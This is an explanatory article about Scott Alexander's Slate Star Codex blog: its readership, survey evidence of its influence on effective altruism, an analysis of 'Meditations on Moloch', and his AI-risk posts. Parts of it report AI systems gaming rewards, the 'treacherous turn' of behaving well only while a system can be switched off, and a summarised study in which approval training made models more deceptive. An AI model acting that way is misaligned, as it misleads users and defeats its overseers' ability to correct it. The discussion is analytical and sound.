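# Slate Star Codex: Scott Alexander's blog and its influence on AI risk thinking

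## The blog, its author and its readers

Slate Star Codex was a blog about science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. A psychiatrist wrote it under the pen name Scott Alexander from 12 February 2013 until June 2020. It was a central meeting place for the rationalist community, which formed around the blog and an older website, LessWrong, and studies how to reason and decide better. Many readers also came through the blog to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, and to the worry that advanced AI could bring catastrophe. One of its best-known essays, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), treats runaway competition as the common cause of many human problems, including AI risk. Alexander took the blog down in 2020 in a dispute with The New York Times. The posts are online again, and he now writes a successor, Astral Codex Ten.

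Alexander had been writing online for years before he started Slate Star Codex. His profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists his LessWrong user name as Yvain, and he also kept a personal blog, Squid314, on LiveJournal. The new blog's name was nearly an anagram of his pen name. By early 2017 he had published about 750 posts on it, roughly one every two days, and an e-book of the whole blog is more than nine thousand pages long.

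Many posts review a book or a body of research at length. In "Face Masks: Much More Than You Wanted To Know" (March 2020), Alexander reviewed the medical studies and concluded that masks probably do protect the general public under certain conditions, contrary to early guidance from US health authorities. He opened some posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident he was in what followed. A 2013 post coined "Lizardman's Constant" for the roughly 4% of poll answers that people give insincerely. Another post that year was a long rebuttal of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement then growing online. He also wrote fiction, including short stories for the blog and a serial novel, *Unsong*.

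AI was one of many subjects Alexander wrote about. *What is Astral Codex Ten?* lists nine that his articles tend to cover, with AI seventh. In 2017 he asked readers which topics they wanted more of, and the averages in Alexander (2017), *SSC Survey 2017 Results*, cover science, politics, book reviews, rationality and "silly" articles, but not AI. The same survey had one question on superintelligent AI, next to one on bioterrorism, and a commenter expressed surprise at the "middling results on AI risk". People who read the blog for psychiatry or politics would therefore have come across the AI posts too. They were probably harder to reach by other means than people who went looking for writing about AI.

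### The two communities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009. His long series of essays there on probability and errors in reasoning gave the rationalist community much of its vocabulary. Alexander describes the community as a mostly online subculture whose members try to "figure out how to distinguish truth from falsehood", and says that his blog grew out of it. Editors of the LessWrong wiki once called Slate Star Codex the most popular blog in the movement. It was also an easier place for newcomers to begin, because they could read a post about antidepressants, for example, without first working through Yudkowsky's essays.

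The community's concern with AI rests on a few ideas that Alexander's readers would have met repeatedly. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people want. Yudkowsky had argued since the early 2000s, at first under the name "Friendly AI", that this is a hard technical problem. Bostrom gave the standard version of the underlying claim that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring better goals.

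A hard takeoff is a jump from modest AI to superintelligence within days or months, too fast for others to react. In the proposed mechanism, an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself, and the improved version is even better at improving itself. Yudkowsky defended the idea in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower progress spread across many parties. The disagreement matters greatly because a slow takeoff lets people find and correct the faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, while a hard takeoff may leave them one attempt at alignment.

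Effective altruism began as a movement more about charity than computing. GiveWell evaluates charities, members of Giving What We Can pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. Alexander often wrote about the movement's questions, such as whether a good deed can cancel out a bad one and how much animals matter. Among his readers with jobs in 2017, the median gift was 0.7% of income, which he called "very disappointing", though 358 of the roughly 3,500 people with usable answers gave 10% or more. Some of them had surely pledged before they saw the blog, so the figure is better evidence of who read it than of how the posts affected their giving.

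Readers also talked to one another in Alexander's regular open threads, where they could raise nearly anything. One of these, *OT14* (Alexander, 2015), drew 642 comments under the rule "no race and gender on the open thread". In the post, Alexander also mentioned a likely visit to readers around Stanford and thanked donors to a fundraiser that had brought in about $2,500. Readers also had a subreddit, a Discord server, and meetups, which readers of the successor blog now hold regularly in about two hundred cities.

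Frequent commenters were a small minority of readers and stood further to the right, so the comment threads were a poor guide to the readership's politics. In a 2017 survey, only 99 of 5,335 respondents commented at least weekly. On a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), with a midpoint of 5.5, readers who never commented averaged 4.5 and those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3.

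Most of what is known about the blog's readers comes from Alexander's own surveys. About 5,500 people answered in 2017, some 7,000 let him publish their responses in 2019, and 8,043 took part in 2020, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), the audio edition of his posts. All were volunteers, and not all answered seriously. In *SSC Survey Results 2019*, Alexander (2019) asked to hear more from the 497 respondents, 6.3% of the total, who had said they were enlightened in the literal Buddhist sense. He also ran experiments on his readers. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) reports a test of whether essays on AI risk persuade. A later Slate Star Codex questionnaire asked readers whether they identified as "aspiring rationalists" or effective altruists, and whether the blog had been "a major contributor" to any of a list of life changes.

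### How people say they found their way in

People writing about the blog most often cite a figure from the 2017 Effective Altruism Survey, which volunteers at the nonprofit Rethink Charity ran from April to June that year. The survey included anyone who could, "however loosely", be described as an effective altruist. In *EA Survey 2017 Series*, Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford ranked where these respondents said they had first heard of the movement. Slate Star Codex came fourth, behind personal contact, LessWrong and a catch-all for other books, articles and posts, and just ahead of 80,000 Hours. It would drop to fifth if the "Other" answers counted as a source.

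Alexander had helped to distribute that survey, so it may have oversampled his readers and inflated the blog's rank. McGeoch and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* post on method illustrates this kind of error with an invented example. Suppose the blog has 500 effective altruists among its readers, all men, and 400 of them respond, while a Facebook group has 1,000, all women, and 100 respond. Men then make up a third of the population and 80% of the sample. However, Alexander's reader survey two months earlier had found many more effective altruists than the movement's own survey reached among his readers, so many of them were missing from the sample too. Without a census of the movement, nobody can say which error was larger.

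A separate analysis by Mulcahy and colleagues provides a partial check. It covers 406 respondents who belonged to the movement's main Facebook group and had joined effective altruism in 2016 or 2017. Their top five answers were personal contact (19%), "other" (17%), 80,000 Hours (10%), the book *Doing Good Better* (7%) and a TED talk (6%). The blog was not among them. Facebook members aren't a neutral sample either, but the blog's fourth place seems to depend a good deal on who is asked.

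Later editions of the EA Survey changed the question to "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" and allowed one answer. The blog's share was 5% in 2018 and 6.8% in 2019, when 2,137 people answered, though the categories changed between those years. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, with 1,912 answers, showed a fall of between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, which puts the blog near 5%. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, with more than 3,500 respondents, listed the blog among the sources in decline, at 4.4%.

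The share then rebounded to 8.4% in 2024, by which time the blog had become Astral Codex Ten. When the analysts excluded everyone who had reached the survey through the blog, the 2024 share fell to 4.6%. That correction goes too far, because people who discovered effective altruism through a blog are the most likely to follow its link to a survey. The true figure for 2024 plausibly lies between 4.6% and 8.4%.

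First contact also captures only part of the blog's influence. In 2024, respondents could select every factor that had been important in getting them involved, and 25.4% selected the blog, or 16.8% excluding those who had first found the movement through it. The less engaged selected it more often (31%) than the highly engaged (20.6%), so much of its effect seems to have been on people who remained less involved in the movement.

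Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, has studied a smaller and more committed group. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey in late 2020 of 217 people, most of whom the funder had invited because it expected their careers to do unusual good for the long-term future. In their accounts of how they first met effective altruism or related ideas, a school class came up more often than Slate Star Codex, which surprised Rose. Only 4% mentioned a class, so the blog can have introduced at most eight of these people. It is also absent from Rose's two lists of the strongest influences overall, which include the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer.

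In 2023 the funder repeated the exercise with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They named, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, which could include personal ones such as a partner. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 9 of them (3%) listed Alexander's writing. Yudkowsky's writing got 37 mentions and Bostrom's got 12, while 82 people named a university group. With so few mentions, inviting a few different people could have halved or doubled Alexander's count. Still, he was close to Bostrom, who wrote the standard book on the subject, and well behind Yudkowsky.

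This evidence depends on how well people know their own histories. They can report that they read the blog and that it mattered to them, but they are much less reliable on what came first, perhaps five years earlier, or on what they would have done without it. A reader of Slate Star Codex in 2015 was quite likely to encounter effective altruism somewhere else. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Rose examined 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth, after seeing a list of organisations and writings, picked a top influence over one they had named unprompted minutes before. He suspects that people asked whether something helped them sometimes answer whether they like it.

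The surveys can also understate Alexander's influence. A person who learned of AI risk from a friend, who had learned of it from Alexander, will tick "personal contact". The surveys also reach people who got involved or came close, and mostly miss readers who considered the same arguments and were not persuaded. The answers therefore cannot show what share of readers were persuaded.

### After Slate Star Codex

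Alexander launched Astral Codex Ten on 21 January 2021. A commenter there recalled that Alexander had already considered the title when he left LiveJournal. In 2025 he joined Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others in publishing "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027.

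## The argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on 30 July 2014. He built it around the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed children, stands for everything crushing about modern civilization. Alexander used the name for the force that seems to push people into outcomes none of them wants. He argued that picturing society's ills as the work of one mind makes it easier to notice that no mind is in charge.

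Alexander begins with an imaginary country to show that a system can last even if no one supports it. The example develops Bostrom's remark about a dystopia without a dictator. The country has two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because they expect the others to kill anyone who stops. The others would do so for fear of being killed themselves.

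Alexander then draws the idea of a multipolar trap from fourteen cases he considers real. People or groups competing for something, such as profit or votes, get a chance to do better by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance gain ground, while those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

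In ten of the cases, competition is fierce enough to eliminate holdouts. They include sweatshops, arms races, cancer, governments that undercut one another's taxes, and parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools. In another of the ten, rats on an island breed until food runs short, and the rats that compose art lose out to those that only forage. The other four cases are education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress. In these, an outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition from making everything worse, but nobody inside the system can improve matters either. For example, a scientist waits for everyone else to adopt stricter statistics because, if she adopted them alone, she would report fewer striking results than her rivals.

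### The fish farm

The numerical example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critique of libertarianism that Alexander wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017. A thousand separately owned fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all the farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

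If *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

These match the figures in the FAQ, except for a one-dollar error. Alexander says an owner gains $300 by disconnecting his filter, but the owner also loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299. The owner gains that much however many others have already disconnected, which is why the lake is a trap. His waste costs the other 999 farms a total of $999, so the farms as a group lose $700. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they would make if everyone filtered, but none of them would gain by reconnecting alone.

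A voluntary pact has the same problem. In the FAQ, every farmer signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, so the signers begin to drop out. Alexander's remedy is for somebody to declare himself King of the Lake and use force against anyone without a filter. A reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help because waste drifts across the boundaries, which is why Alexander chose fish farming as his example.

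The lake and the shock country are different problems, although Alexander treats them as one. A citizen who knew that everyone else had stopped the shocks would stop too, so a single announcement that everyone trusted could end the system for good. A fish farmer who knew that everyone else was filtering would still gain $299 a month by cheating, so he needs a continuing reason to keep his filter on.

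### What holds the traps back

By this reasoning, competition should have reduced everyone to bare subsistence long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why it hasn't, and argues that technology will undermine each.

Spare resources are the most obvious check on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first scavengers to find it have plenty to eat until they multiply and finish it. Alexander thinks humanity is now in a similar period, which Hanson calls the "dream time", with enough slack for art and philosophy. Technology created this surplus but could also end it, if minds that run on computers can copy themselves until they fill all the available hardware.

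There are also physical limits to how far a competitor can go. A slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants to outbreed its neighbors must wait nine months for each baby. Stimulants and tracking devices would weaken the first limit, and a robot needs no sleep. Copying would remove the limit on breeding. To support this part of the argument, Alexander cites the historian John Moes's view that slavery in the American South was economically inefficient. A long reply to the essay on the blog Nintil cites the economic historian Robert Fogel for the opposite view. If Fogel is right, cruelty was more profitable than Alexander supposed, and physical limits were a weaker protection to begin with.

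Some competition happens to serve human values. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia must grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept, and a politician has to please voters. But the plantation serves its customers and workers only as long as it needs them. It might find a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge, or a robot that picks coffee more cheaply. Alexander expected machines to displace workers until the economy no longer needed humans as workers or customers. He also feared that propaganda could let parties win votes without governing well.

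That leaves coordination, by which Alexander means agreement plus enforcement. Governments, schools, religions and students who shun cheats all provide it. But these institutions consist of people competing for jobs and status, so they fall into traps of their own. The internet makes organizing easier, but it also supports untraceable markets that no government can police. A superintelligence would be stronger than everyone else put together, so nobody could enforce an agreement against it.

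### Two endings and a gardener

Alexander thought this could end in two ways. In the first, which Yudkowsky feared, a misaligned superintelligence uses up everything in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, classically making paper clips. In the second, which Hanson had forecast without sharing Alexander's horror, emulated human minds copy and edit themselves. Alexander expected them to remove whatever didn't help them compete, including love and art. Following Bostrom, he added that consciousness might disappear too, leaving a thriving economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

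Only the world of copied minds follows directly from the argument about traps. A lone superintelligence making paper clips has no rivals, and Alexander attributes that disaster to people not being clever enough to give it the right goal. Nintil objects, with some justification, that the essay has changed the subject since its example of the fish farmers. The argument about traps can be connected to the paper clip disaster by supposing that AI developers skimp on safety because their competitors do, but the essay does not say this explicitly.

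Alexander argued that a government can act as a gardener for one country, but other countries go on competing with it. A lasting gardener would need to have no competitors anywhere. He therefore hoped for a single superintelligence that holds human values and can permanently suppress every rival. He relied on a hard takeoff to put it out of its rivals' reach. If several systems took off at once, he wrote, "we would be super-doomed".

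### The answer to Nick Land

Part of the essay addresses neoreactionaries, who had described much the same process but drawn different conclusions from it. The philosopher Nick Land used the word "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", for the laws that decide which societies survive. Land thought that societies that defy these laws, for instance by spending heavily on people who cannot support themselves, decline and deserve to. He concluded that people should conform to the laws.

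Alexander replied that people are not rewarded for obeying this process. Evolution produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and social evolution does not select for the well-being of people in a society either. A custom that makes a country strong may make its citizens miserable, and the next round of competition may destroy the country anyway. He thought Land had understood nearly everything except Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so whatever wins the competition need not be worth anything.

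Alexander was much warmer towards another neoreactionary, Warg Franklin, who wanted to master these forces within a walled garden, a strictly hierarchical state that would control its economy and its ideas. Alexander said he might agree with Franklin more than he had ever agreed with anyone, but then raised an objection that seems decisive. Rivals outside the wall keep competing, and the garden can lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more of its wealth on the wall. He had less patience with Hurlock, a critic of Franklin who thought people should not try to master these forces at all. The podcast Very Bad Wizards later asked whether the essay was too friendly to Land, although Alexander rejects Land's conclusion outright. Critics made the same complaint about the blog as a whole.

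### Objections

Nintil's main objection is that Alexander assumes people are wholly selfish. The reply suggests that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. In Alexander's imagined country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks, family members who trust one another would admit over dinner that the system is absurd. They would then tell their friends, and the rules would soon lapse. That seems right if trust is all people need, but real police states recruit informers to make such conversations dangerous.

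A slight relaxation of selfishness is not enough in the lake example. A farmer who cared about other people's money 5% as much as his own would count the $999 of harm he does as about $50, well short of the $299 he gains. He would have to care about 30% as much. Other motives, including guilt and a wish to be trusted, could close the gap. Very Bad Wizards asked whether Alexander had neglected Joe Henrich and Robert Frank, who study how norms and emotions sustain cooperation.

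Nintil also makes a better argument, which is that most real dilemmas recur. Suppose the farmers agree that if anyone cheats, they will all disconnect their filters for good. A farmer who cheats then makes an extra $299 in the first month and loses $700 in every month after that. Cheating is a bad deal for anyone who values a dollar next month at more than about 30 cents today. So the FAQ is wrong that a self-interested person never has an incentive to use a filter. Still, under this agreement one broken filter could ruin a thousand farms. Repetition also doesn't help in a contest that someone can win outright, because the losers get no later round in which to punish the winner. Alexander thought the race to superintelligence would be such a contest.

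Communities have also solved such problems without a king. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had been fighting over the best spots, so they began drawing lots for them each September and moving along one place every day. Anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could police the system themselves.

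In his FAQ, Alexander anticipates this objection by citing the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen saw the danger and kept fishing. The example is awkward for him because the government was already regulating the catch. Canada had set quotas for that cod since the 1970s, but they were too high, partly because its scientists overestimated the stock. "Meditations on Moloch" offers a better reply, since it counts guilds, traditions and shunning as coordination, and Alanya's rules are agreement plus enforcement. Ostrom's cases do refute the idea that enforcement has to come from a state. They are weaker evidence about rivals who are scattered around the world and can hide what they are doing, and those rivals matter most for Alexander's conclusion.

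Alexander also drew objections for writing that a monarch has permanently won every competition and so stands outside all incentives. Nintil points out that monarchs compete with other monarchs. They also have rivals at home. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every ruler depends on supporters, such as generals and officials, who will defect if someone else offers more. Alexander was not recommending monarchy, and said that giving one person total control risks a Stalin. His answer to Franklin also concedes the point about foreign rivals. A superintelligent gardener would escape both problems because it would need no generals and face no equals, but for the same reason nobody could remove it if its values turned out to be wrong.

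The most serious difficulty with Alexander's solution is that it requires a hard takeoff, because a slower one would probably leave several powerful systems competing in the same trap. "Meditations on Moloch" does not explain how anyone would check the winning system's values in the little time a hard takeoff allows, or who would decide which human values to include. Alexander argues that a risky plan is better than none because every other path ends in defeat.

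That defense depends on the other paths being hopeless. Nintil thinks they aren't, noting that nuclear stockpiles have shrunk and that studies of pollution have not found countries racing to the bottom. An AI might also be designed to respect people's rights without ruling them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in the rationalist community, accepts in *Perfect Competition* that perfect competition would destroy every value except winning. He reasons that actual competition must be imperfect, since plenty of value remains. Alexander could agree, because his four restraints explain why it is imperfect. They disagree about whether it will stay that way. On this question, the essay offers plausible stories about technology but doesn't estimate how likely they are or how soon they might come true.

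Alexander later put more weight on the benefits of competition. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he contrasted Moloch, meaning total competition, with "Slack", its total absence, and argued that evolution works best somewhere between them. With no competition, animals would never evolve eyes. This doesn't contradict the earlier essay, since a gardener could presumably allow limited competition, but it makes the case for abolishing competition look less simple.

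### Later uses of the idea

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took an early interest, writing in *Moloch* that the institute might research the idea. By 2023 the word had spread to popular discussion of AI. It came up repeatedly in a podcast interview with the physicist Max Tegmark about slowing AI development, according to ARKIMEDZ's *Understanding Moloch* (2023), a blog post by a listener trying to work out what the word meant. Another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch* (2023), used the adjective "Molochian".

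*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) turned the idea into an experiment, testing whether training language models to win over an audience makes the models less honest. In a Language Log post also titled *Moloch's bargain*, the linguist Mark Liberman wondered why the bargain was with Moloch rather than another false god, and found the answer in the paper's bibliography, which lists Alexander's essay.

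El and Zou tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two versions of a message, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. In "rejection fine-tuning", the researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its untrained original, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

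The table gives some of the results. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of messages with the problem.

| Task | Model and training | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
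| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although nothing in the product description supported this. The paper's abstract combines results from different training runs, which makes some of the trade-offs look neater than they were. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3-point gain had a rise of only 5.7%. The percentage increases can also mislead because most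 of the problems were rare to start with. The largest, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, was a change from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

Two rows of the table fit the theory badly. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, so the deception may have been a side effect of the training. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

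El and Zou tested whether the simulated buyers resembled real ones by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be chance. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans, though the test does not show whether false claims persuaded them. The experiment also covers only the first half of a multipolar trap, in which one competitor gains by giving something up. To test the second half, researchers would have to train all the competitors and see whether each became less honest but ended up with the same share of customers as before.

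## The posts on AI risk and whether they changed minds

"Meditations on Moloch" relied on a hard takeoff without arguing for one. Alexander made the argument the following year, in several posts for readers who thought it was silly or too early to worry about AI.

### Whether to start early

In May 2015 a commenter challenged Alexander to give the short case for taking AI risk seriously. His answer became "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work", a post on Slate Star Codex built on five premises. In brief:

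1. Humanity will eventually create human-level AI, unless it destroys itself first.
2. Progress will continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such an AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals match ours.
4. Researchers can already do useful work on alignment.
5. They should start now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three premises and about 50% confident in each of the last two. If each figure assumes the premises before it, the probability that all five are true is a little over 20%. A one-in-five chance of making extinction less likely could still justify a good deal of research, and hardly anyone was doing any. Alexander pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as the world had ever spent on AI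 risk.

His commenters mostly did not dispute the first three premises. But a LessWrong reader pointed out in *SSC discussion no time like the present for AI safety work* that "eventually" has no date, so someone who sees almost no chance of powerful AI before the year 3000 can accept the premise and still ignore the problem for now.

Most of the resistance was to the idea that anyone could do useful work so early. Commenters said that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied that early researchers could look for faults common to very broad classes of minds without needing to write code for a future AI. For example, a system that learns from rewards may seize control of its own reward signal, which he called wireheading. A system that multiplies probabilities by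 payoffs may obey anyone who makes a big enough threat, however unbelievable. A system that takes orders literally may kill the hungry when told to end world hunger.

Some of these examples have held up better than others. Systems that game their rewards soon became familiar. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI on a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. Unbelievable threats have played little part in practical work. Chatbots trained on human writing usually understand what people mean, so literal-mindedness has been less of a problem than the post suggests. However, Alexander also said the hard part would be making an AI care what people mean.

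The best evidence that researchers could do useful work without waiting for human-level AI came within two years. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and developers later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions. But Christiano's team experimented on simple systems, while Alexander had mainly recommended philosophy. The method also helped turn language models into products, so it may have sped up the AI race as well as improving the models' behavior.

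Alexander gave two reasons not to leave the problem to people who will know what advanced AI looks like. The first was what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while people can switch it off and changes once they can't, so tests on weaker systems are falsely reassuring. The second was that a hard takeoff would leave no time. The first reason is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that a "dog-level" AI would never learn to hack its reward mechanism, yet earlier in the same post he described a primitive program, produced by simulated evolution, that had set its own score to an absurdly high number. If weak systems already show some of the faults, people can learn more by trial and error than he allowed.

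### What AI researchers think

Journalists often wrote that real AI experts were not worried, and quoted the same few sceptics as evidence. Alexander answered with his own list of researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015). Everyone on it had to work in AI and be either a full professor at a good university who had many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (runaway progress driven by AI), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

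The list included ten contemporary researchers, among them Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. Alexander added Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

The list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was worried, since a single example is enough. It doesn't show what the field as a whole thought, because Alexander picked people for their opinions. He could have found ten such names whether 2% or 80% of researchers agreed with them. The "or both" wording also let him include people who weren't worried at all, such as Hans Moravec, who expected robots to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

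A commenter added that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to go into the field, much as astrophysicists may be unusually hopeful about life on Mars. Alexander said he could accept that objection, but not from anyone who also dismissed outsiders as ignorant, because then nobody would be left to trust.

He also argued that the two camps barely disagreed. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on research. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab and the best-known sceptic, as saying that people should think about even a very unlikely AI uprising and design precautions. Alexander's description was fair in 2015, but by 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to the training of large models.

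In a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander went through the results of a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who had written to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 replies. Grace's team chose people by where they had presented their work, not by what they believed, so for the first time Alexander could say what share of a defined group held each view. However, nearly four in five didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

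The forecasts were close to useless for predicting dates because they depended so much on how the question was worded. On average, respondents gave even odds that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2062. When the question was about every occupation instead, which amounts to the same thing, the date was 2139.

The answers on risk were more informative. Grace's team presented Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might pursue goals that people don't share. Seventy percent of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% ranked that problem among the most important in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems. Researchers tended to agree with Alexander on the points he was confident about and to disagree where he thought he had an even chance of being right.

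Alexander suspected that many of the respondents accepted the argument but failed to act on it, like people who agree that they should give their luxury budget to the poor and go on buying luxuries. A kinder explanation is that they doubted AI would improve so quickly, which would be a decent reason to think the work can wait. Half of the respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40% chance or less of being broadly right. When they were asked specifically about a leap from human-level AI to something vastly better within two years, the median answer was 10%.

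In the same survey, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and Alexander hoped that share would pass half in the next survey. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, it was 70%.

### Whether to publish powerful AI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would be safer than a few, because if a "Dr. Evil" misused one, other people's AIs would contain him. Altman said anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

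Alexander replied within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because anyone who could control the first superintelligence at all would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing because he just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is therefore faster, and Dr. Good's best hope is that the best researchers join him and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, the most careless person in the world can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

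Alexander made clear that this conclusion assumes both that AI is hard to control and that there will be a hard takeoff. If AI improves slowly instead, he wrote, there will probably be many systems of similar strength that people can adjust as they go, and then OpenAI's plan makes good sense.

Alexander argued for a hard takeoff mainly from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Chimpanzee and human brains differ more in size than in design, so once programmers understand the basic principles, perhaps when AI reaches the level of a cow, the rest could be a matter of simulating more neurons. This argument is suggestive at best. Much of the difference between people with spears and people with nuclear weapons is knowledge accumulated over thousands of years of trial and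 error, which a larger brain wouldn't provide.

The post is weakest on the dangers of keeping AI closed. Alexander expected governments to break up any company that grew too strong. He argued that if an AI could beat the US military before anyone reacted, that would be a hard takeoff, and in that case he strongly opposed publishing the research. He preferred constitutional government to Google secretly taking over the world, but thought a Google takeover would be far less bad than extinction. That may be right, but the comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is, which he didn't estimate.

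Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took up these points in March 2016 in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions have, and that the winner of the race would already be using it efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden further leap. He added that knowledge has to come from dealing with the world, which takes time. He also objected to the idea of simply adding neurons, because larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, so each added neuron takes more resources than the last.

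Hibbard, though, expected a slow takeoff to end with a few large AIs shaping everyone's lives rather than many equal ones, because intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. He feared most that the owners of these AIs would use them to manipulate the public, and he asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good if Dr. Good worked in secret. He thought governments could find and stop secret projects if the public strongly supported transparency.

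His forecast that a few rich organizations would lead has held up well. His case for open source is less convincing. His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide software that cheated on emissions tests. But outside researchers exposed the discrepancy without seeing the code, by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Inspectors could test an AI in a similar way without giving a copy to Dr. Amoral.

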